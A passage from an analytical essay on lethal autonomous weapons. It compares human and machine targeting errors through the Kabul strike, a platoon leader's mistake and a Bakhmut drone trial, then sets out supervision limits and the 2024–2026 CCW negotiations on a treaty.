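On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a strike cell in Qatar made a series of mistaken assumptions over eight hours. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, including 22 involved in the operation.

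Said found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Stars and Stripes (2021) also lists the heightened threat as a cause. Said told reporters he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. According to Janes, the likely failure was in linking it to a particular house and car. Said recommended safeguards against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike.

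Confirmation bias is close to what Arkin means by scenario fulfilment, so the case supports his account of how people go wrong. It also shows that moving people out of physical danger doesn't prevent such errors on its own, because the strike cell was in another country. It is much less clear that an autonomous weapon would have done better. A recogniser could have followed the car perfectly and still led to the same deaths, because people had connected the car to the wrong intelligence. Software that connects reports can also become too confident, for example by counting one report several times.

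The full report was classified, so outsiders could not check how each assumption led to the next. Said repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from the strike, which he called "very unique", but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises serious questions about the programme's methods. A single strike can reveal a cause of error, but more cases are needed to estimate how often it occurs.

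### A platoon leader's mistake

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws nearly the opposite lesson from his own mistake. His essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. His platoon had been in the field for twenty hours and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

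Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to judge which. He thinks AI compares the scene with learned patterns but doesn't understand it, and that more data or computing power won't fix this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

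The essay makes a better case for what people can do than for how reliably they do it. Ramos had experienced troops, air support and several reports that agreed, and he was still wrong. The reports may not have been independent, since soldiers who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to interpret movement as hostile. The difference between computing and judging also doesn't show which produces fewer mistakes. A system with no understanding of children might classify the child correctly more often than an exhausted platoon leader would.

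Human judgement does have some value when the evidence is inadequate, because a soldier can notice that a situation makes no sense, call out, move to a better position or wait. Ramos could also tell his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. That didn't help the wounded men, but it gave the army someone who could explain what he had believed and why.

Arkin and Ramos disagree most directly about close combat. Arkin later wrote that autonomous weapons should have only limited uses, while still calling the existing level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". These uses include high-intensity war between states and specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. Ramos would keep fighting of the room-clearing kind under human control. Neither gives error rates for soldiers and machines clearing the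 same rooms.

### Fewer errors and more harm

Humans and software are rarely compared on the same task. The Pentagon's figures for Maven are an exception, and they show that human analysts identified objects better than the software did. The figures don't cover decisions about whether to shoot, though, and the analysts would probably have done worse under fire.

Even if a machine makes fewer errors per strike, it could do more harm in total if it is used more often. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes, of which 10 per cent hit something protected, and an autonomous weapon halves that share. Suppose the weapon is also cheaper and needs fewer people, so the army uses it more often. If it carries out more than 2,000 strikes, it will hit protected people or objects more often than the soldiers did.

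| Attacks carried out by | Strikes | Share wrongful | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Machines, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Machines, twice as many strikes | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Machines, three times as many strikes | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Machines, three times as many, with weaker evidence for the extra strikes | 3,000 | 7% | 210 |

The last row assumes that 8 per cent of the extra 2,000 strikes are wrongful. The extra strikes probably would have a higher error rate than the earlier ones, since an army with few weapons normally attacks the targets it is surest of first. The machines still have a lower error rate than the soldiers, but they carry out more than twice as many wrongful strikes.

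More strikes can still result in fewer deaths. If soldiers used large bombs that killed three people per wrongful strike, and small drones killed one, the soldiers' 100 wrongful strikes would kill 300 people and the drones' 210 would kill 210. The extra strikes might also replace artillery fire or shorten the war. A fair count has to cover a whole campaign, including the attacks the army would not have made without the new weapon.

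In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi reports that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven didn't necessarily cause the rise in deaths, because the number of strikes and the kind of fighting can change at the same time. Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that people should ask whether present practice is leading to a more violent future, instead of asking what would make the weapons comply with the law.

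An average error rate also does not show that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. But engineers who find a fault can correct it across the whole fleet, while an army has to train each new group of soldiers.

### Whether the comparison makes sense

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood also rejects direct comparisons between machines and people, because reliability depends on the users and the setting. A robotic rifleman's performance would depend on the people who maintain it, load it and deal with software faults. Wood would instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones.

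This is a good objection to comparing a single score for "the machine" with one for "the soldier", but Arkin's question can still be asked in a better form. A commander has to choose a way to carry out an attack or call it off, so the right thing to compare is the expected harm from each option. Rejecting a weapon because it makes mistakes would be unreasonable if every alternative would kill more civilians.

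Doing better than soldiers is not enough, however. The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons even if angry troops would have behaved worse. The comparison also has to include the best feasible alternative, which may be a trained person assisted by software. Ramos prefers this arrangement, but Arkin mostly compares soldiers with autonomous machines and so leaves it out.

### What a fair trial would look like

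A fair trial would give the same missions to three kinds of team: soldiers with ordinary weapons, soldiers with software that flags contradictions, and soldiers who launch autonomous weapons. Organisers would assign missions at random and use simulated fire. Every team would receive the same intelligence, including some that was wrong, and could wait, seek more information or choose not to attack.

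The conditions of the exercise must not favour either the soldiers or the machines. Rested soldiers at a desk would not make the mistakes that Arkin worries about, so some human teams should start after a night without sleep. The machines should face smoke, unfamiliar vehicles and opponents who have had time to work out how to deceive them. Most of the people and vehicles should be civilian if most are civilian where the army intends to fight.

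People independent of the manufacturer and the teams would record who and what was there. They would count wrongful strikes, missed targets, losses on the team's own side and total attacks. They would also need to test several separately trained versions of the software, because 1,000 runs of one frozen model are more like 1,000 tests of one soldier than a test of 1,000 soldiers.

If soldiers wrongly fired in 2 per cent of scenes and machines in 1 per cent, such a trial would need about 2,300 independent scenes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 20 scenes per team, that means about 115 teams in each group, and more in practice because decisions by the same team tend to be similar.

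Combat records are cheaper but harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the Iranian school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so outsiders could not tell how much of the error was due to the software. A trial would not replace combat records, because it can't show how many more attacks an army will launch once the weapon is cheap.

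### The objection to machines deciding to kill

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if they outperformed human soldiers in every trial. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and Moffett cites a UN and ICRC warning that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line". On this view, a person must make the decision to kill and answer for it. A weapon that matches someone to a target profile treats them as data, even when they are a lawful target and the match is correct.

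Error rates can't settle this objection, because it concerns how the decision is made and would apply equally to a weapon that never hit a civilian. Supporters of the weapons can reply that a person does decide, by activating the weapon, or that a civilian's life matters more than who or what made the decision. The two sides disagree about what counts as deciding and what people owe one another in war. A trial could still show how many civilian deaths each position would lead to. If machines killed fewer civilians, opponents would have to explain why the additional deaths under human control were worth accepting.

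## Human supervision and limits on use

Even people who think that a commander decides to kill by activating a weapon usually want limits on what the weapon can do afterwards. An army can restrict the type of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of strikes. It can also keep a person ready to stop the weapon, or build the weapon to switch itself off. These limits matter most when nobody is sure what the weapon has learned, so they work best if they don't depend on the learned software. A timer can stop a drone after 20 minutes whatever the drone has learned, but a rule to strike only tanks depends on the drone having learned to identify tanks correctly.

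### Limits set before launch

Restricting a weapon to tanks, radars and other military objectives by nature prevents most errors about legal status, because a tank remains a military objective even after its passengers get out. It can also reduce false alarms. On the road where 100 vehicles in 10,000 are military, suppose that 20 of the 100 are tanks and that the recogniser mistakes only one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a tank. A drone limited to tanks raises 19 correct alarms and about five false ones, so 79 per cent are correct, up from 49 per cent. However, the limit excludes the other 76 military vehicles that the recogniser would have detected. The software will still mistake some civilian vehicles for tanks, and the limit does not help if people permit the wrong type of target, as they seem to have done with propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

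Confining a drone to an area at the front may prevent more errors than improving its software. The same recogniser's alarms were 99 per cent correct on a road at the front and 9 per cent correct in a distant town. This limit does not protect wounded soldiers inside the area or farmers who have stayed there. It also works only if the drone can determine its position. Jammers can block satellite signals, and other transmitters can fake them. A drone can avoid both problems by comparing the ground with stored images, but the limit then depends on image matching, which may fail after snow or heavy shelling.

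A time limit reduces the chance that the area will change after the commander last checks it. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an emptied area at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 6 per cent in 20 minutes and 86 per cent in ten hours. The limit should run from the last check of the area, because a vehicle can also arrive while the drone is waiting for take-off. A time limit doesn't prevent recognition errors, which can occur in the first minute of a mission.

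A cap on strikes limits the damage from a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. Each one-way drone can strike only once, so the cap has to apply to the whole group. It is most valuable when the drones share a model. In the extreme case described earlier, all 100 drones hit something protected in one raid out of 20, an average of five wrongful strikes per raid. Suppose the army sends five drones first, uses another aircraft to check what they hit, and sends the other 95 only if the targets were lawful. A bad raid then causes five wrongful strikes instead of 100, and the average falls to one wrongful strike every four raids. If the drones' errors were independent, checking the first five would reveal much less about the rest.

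Self-deactivation deals with weapons that remain dangerous after their mission, such as a drone that has come down in a field with a live warhead. It has no effect until the timer runs out, and it can fail. States have set limits on such failures before, in a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Under the protocol, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. A back-up must disable enough of the remaining mines that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

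### A person who can stop the weapon

A supervisor can react to something nobody planned for, such as a funeral procession entering the area, while a timer or a boundary cannot. But people tend to notice less when software handles most of a task. In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, most students followed it, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

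Students in a laboratory have less training than soldiers and less at stake. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of experience in 2024 by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among the most experienced. Good training should therefore help, but training can also create over-trust, as the US Army's training of Patriot crews did.

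A supervisor who spots a mistake also needs time to act. If a drone flies at 25 metres a second and its camera can only recognise a vehicle within 250 metres, the supervisor has ten seconds, minus any delay on the video link, to look, decide and send a command. By comparison, Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked.

An operator who supervises several drones has less time to check each decision. If ten drones each flag a vehicle every two minutes, that makes 300 decisions an hour, and an operator who takes 20 seconds over each can check only 180. The drones would strike the other 120 vehicles unchecked if they were set to strike unless someone objects, but they would hold fire if they needed approval.

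The same choice matters when jamming cuts the link. This example uses the 95 correct alarms and 99 false alarms from the original region and assumes that every strike hits. It also assumes that a supervisor with a working link stops 80 per cent of the wrongful strikes and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of the lawful ones.

| Arrangement | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
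| No supervisor | 95 | 99 |
| Strikes unless the supervisor objects, link always works | 90 | 20 |
| Strikes unless the supervisor objects, half the links jammed | 93 | 59 |
| Holds fire until the supervisor approves, half the links jammed | 45 | 10 |

With half the links jammed, requiring human approval spares about 50 civilian vehicles but lets nearly as many military ones escape. Armies want autonomy largely to keep such targets from escaping. Supervision is therefore weakest where autonomous drones are most useful, and the enemy partly determines where that is by jamming. An army can avoid some of this trade-off by having a person choose the target before the link fails, as with lock-on. It can also guide drones through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

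### The trial near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer disclosed a trial from about 2024 in which nobody could have intervened, because the ten drones used had no radio link. They flew to an area near Bakhmut, an eastern Ukrainian city that Russia had captured in 2023, where their users had set them to attack whatever they found. According to the manufacturer, the drones killed Russian soldiers.

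Because the target profile was so broad and the drones could not be recalled, the legality of the trial depended almost entirely on the choice of area. If the commander had good grounds to expect only Russian troops and equipment there, the trial might have complied with the principle of distinction although the drones could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Using the same ten drones over an inhabited village would plainly have been indiscriminate, even if their software had worked identically.

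An area without civilians can still contain protected people. If one in 100 of the possible targets was protected, ten strikes had about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one protected person. If one in five was protected, the chance was 89 per cent. A proportion as high as one in five is possible close to a front line, where there may be many wounded soldiers and medics. Wood's suggested limit of a single strike might not have protected the wounded here. Each drone could presumably strike only once, but a second drone could have hit a soldier wounded by the first.

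The account comes from the drones' maker, which has a commercial interest in showing that they worked. Lawyers would mainly want to know how and how recently the commander had checked the area, and the manufacturer is not the best source for that.

### What the Geneva text asks of learned weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on "elements of an instrument", provisions that could go into either a treaty or a non-binding document. The group decided by consensus, so a single state could block any wording.

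The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, included most of the limits an army might set for itself. It asked states to restrict the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of strikes. It also asked them to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon can deactivate or destroy itself. A drone without an antenna could apparently meet this requirement with just a timer that shuts it down.

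The draft also prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This rule is close to the ICRC's argument about unpredictable weapons, but it concerns a weapon's effects rather than how the weapon works. Whether it prohibits using a particular weapon can depend on how precisely users must anticipate those effects. Before the Bakhmut trial, the drones' users could anticipate up to ten explosions in a known area, but not who or what each drone would hit.

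The draft asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports concern about the word "significantly", which would permit small changes. The term "mission parameters" may leave a larger gap. If the parameters permit attacks on tanks and a drone learns in flight to classify excavators as tanks, it will strike excavators even though its written parameters have not changed.

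Another provision covered changes between missions and called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on targeting or expected effects. Because small changes can add up over several retrainings, as they did with the farm lorry, reviewers would have to compare each new version with the version lawyers originally approved as well as the previous one.

The December draft called only for the people responsible for a weapon to understand its capabilities, limitations and expected effects, with the help of testing and realistic simulations. It did not include the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability", an omission that Acheson reports participants noticed in a January consultation. The July draft included the terms, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of that draft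 as requiring all four.

Traceability and explainability are easily confused. Britain told the group that traceability generally means being able to reconstruct a system's history, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Explainability concerns whether the people who rely on an output can understand why the system produced it. An army can keep records of each drone's training data and software version at its base. But if a one-way drone has no communications link, the images that triggered its strike are usually destroyed with it, so investigators may be able to trace how the model was developed but not why it chose to strike.

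Governments were still arguing about the terms in the final week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain said that none of the technical terms had a distinct legal meaning and suggested referring to explainability alone instead of traceability. Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" before some of the terms. Ukraine supported keeping predictability and reliability, arguing that any responsible commander would want both. The qualifiers don't specify how much is enough, whereas the protocol on mines did so with failure rates. A similar figure for recognition errors would be harder to set, because the error rate changes with place and weather.

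The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, compares the report's definition with earlier drafts. The December text described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology, whereas the final report refers to weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch said that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because a network can combine different sensors and weapons for each attack, and the new wording might cover any component that could contribute. That would also make limits harder to apply, since a cap on "the system's" strikes depends on knowing which components belong to the system.

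The final definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". According to a transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch said the definition covers a weapon that chooses among the members of a category, such as a class of vehicle. He distinguished this from a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as one formation. On this reading, the definition covers a drone that searches a town for propane tanks, but it might not cover one sent against an identified column of vehicles, even if the drone chooses which vehicle to hit.

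The restriction on changing mission parameters seems to have been kept in some form. Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. It is less clear what happened to the four terms. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the safeguards were based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. His description is closer to the December wording, but a short summary could easily have left out the more specific terms.

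Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the ICRC and governments want

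The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military objectives by nature, and only in places without civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use and require supervision by a person who can step in.

In its August working paper, the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it lacked a ban on targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The December draft had in fact used the vaguer phrase "military objects", which could also include a requisitioned bus.

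The proposed ban would cover weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people. Most of the quoted wording comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC worries about the difficulty of recognising wounded and surrendering soldiers, and also that police forces might adopt such weapons and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them. A limit on area would not address the last two concerns.

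The ban would have made the Bakhmut trial unlawful if the drones could select soldiers as targets, even if there were no civilians in the area. Critics can fairly object that the ban would also forbid attacks on able-bodied enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets. The ICRC thinks the risk of violations justifies this. The ban would also be easier to apply than existing law, since commanders would not have to estimate how many people in an area were wounded.

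Many governments want a treaty, though the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states took that view. In November 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

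Austria argued for a treaty at the September meeting. It said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons, and that differing national interpretations of the law could undermine it. It also argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

Russia told the same meeting that international law, including IHL, already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and said autonomous weapons could comply with IHL better and do less harm. Russia called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes.

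The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026). JURIST reports that in November the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Türkiye said that the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that the report's references to human judgement and control do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

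China and Britain took less definite positions in September. China supported a mandate acceptable to everyone and the continued development of rules within the CCW. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the group's results and could attract broad support.

The argument for relying on existing law has some merit. The ICRC itself thinks current rules already prohibit the most unpredictable weapons, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. But lawyers who apply the same rules disagree about basic questions, such as whether one launch with twenty strikes counts as one attack or twenty, and these disagreements would remain if each state decided for itself what form control should take.

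Specific limits would also be easier for outsiders to check. Investigators can tell from a wreck whether a drone had an antenna or a self-destruct device, but they can't easily tell whether its user had good grounds to anticipate the effects, as the more general rule requires. A state could still comply with a rule on equipment by fitting an antenna that stops working as soon as the enemy turns on a jammer.

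### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, and JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

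Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The talks were private, so Løvold's account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

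The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide afterwards whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any member can still block a treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward" and said that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

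Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks had failed to produce a ban. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's two bans without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. Neither joined the treaties on mines or cluster munitions.
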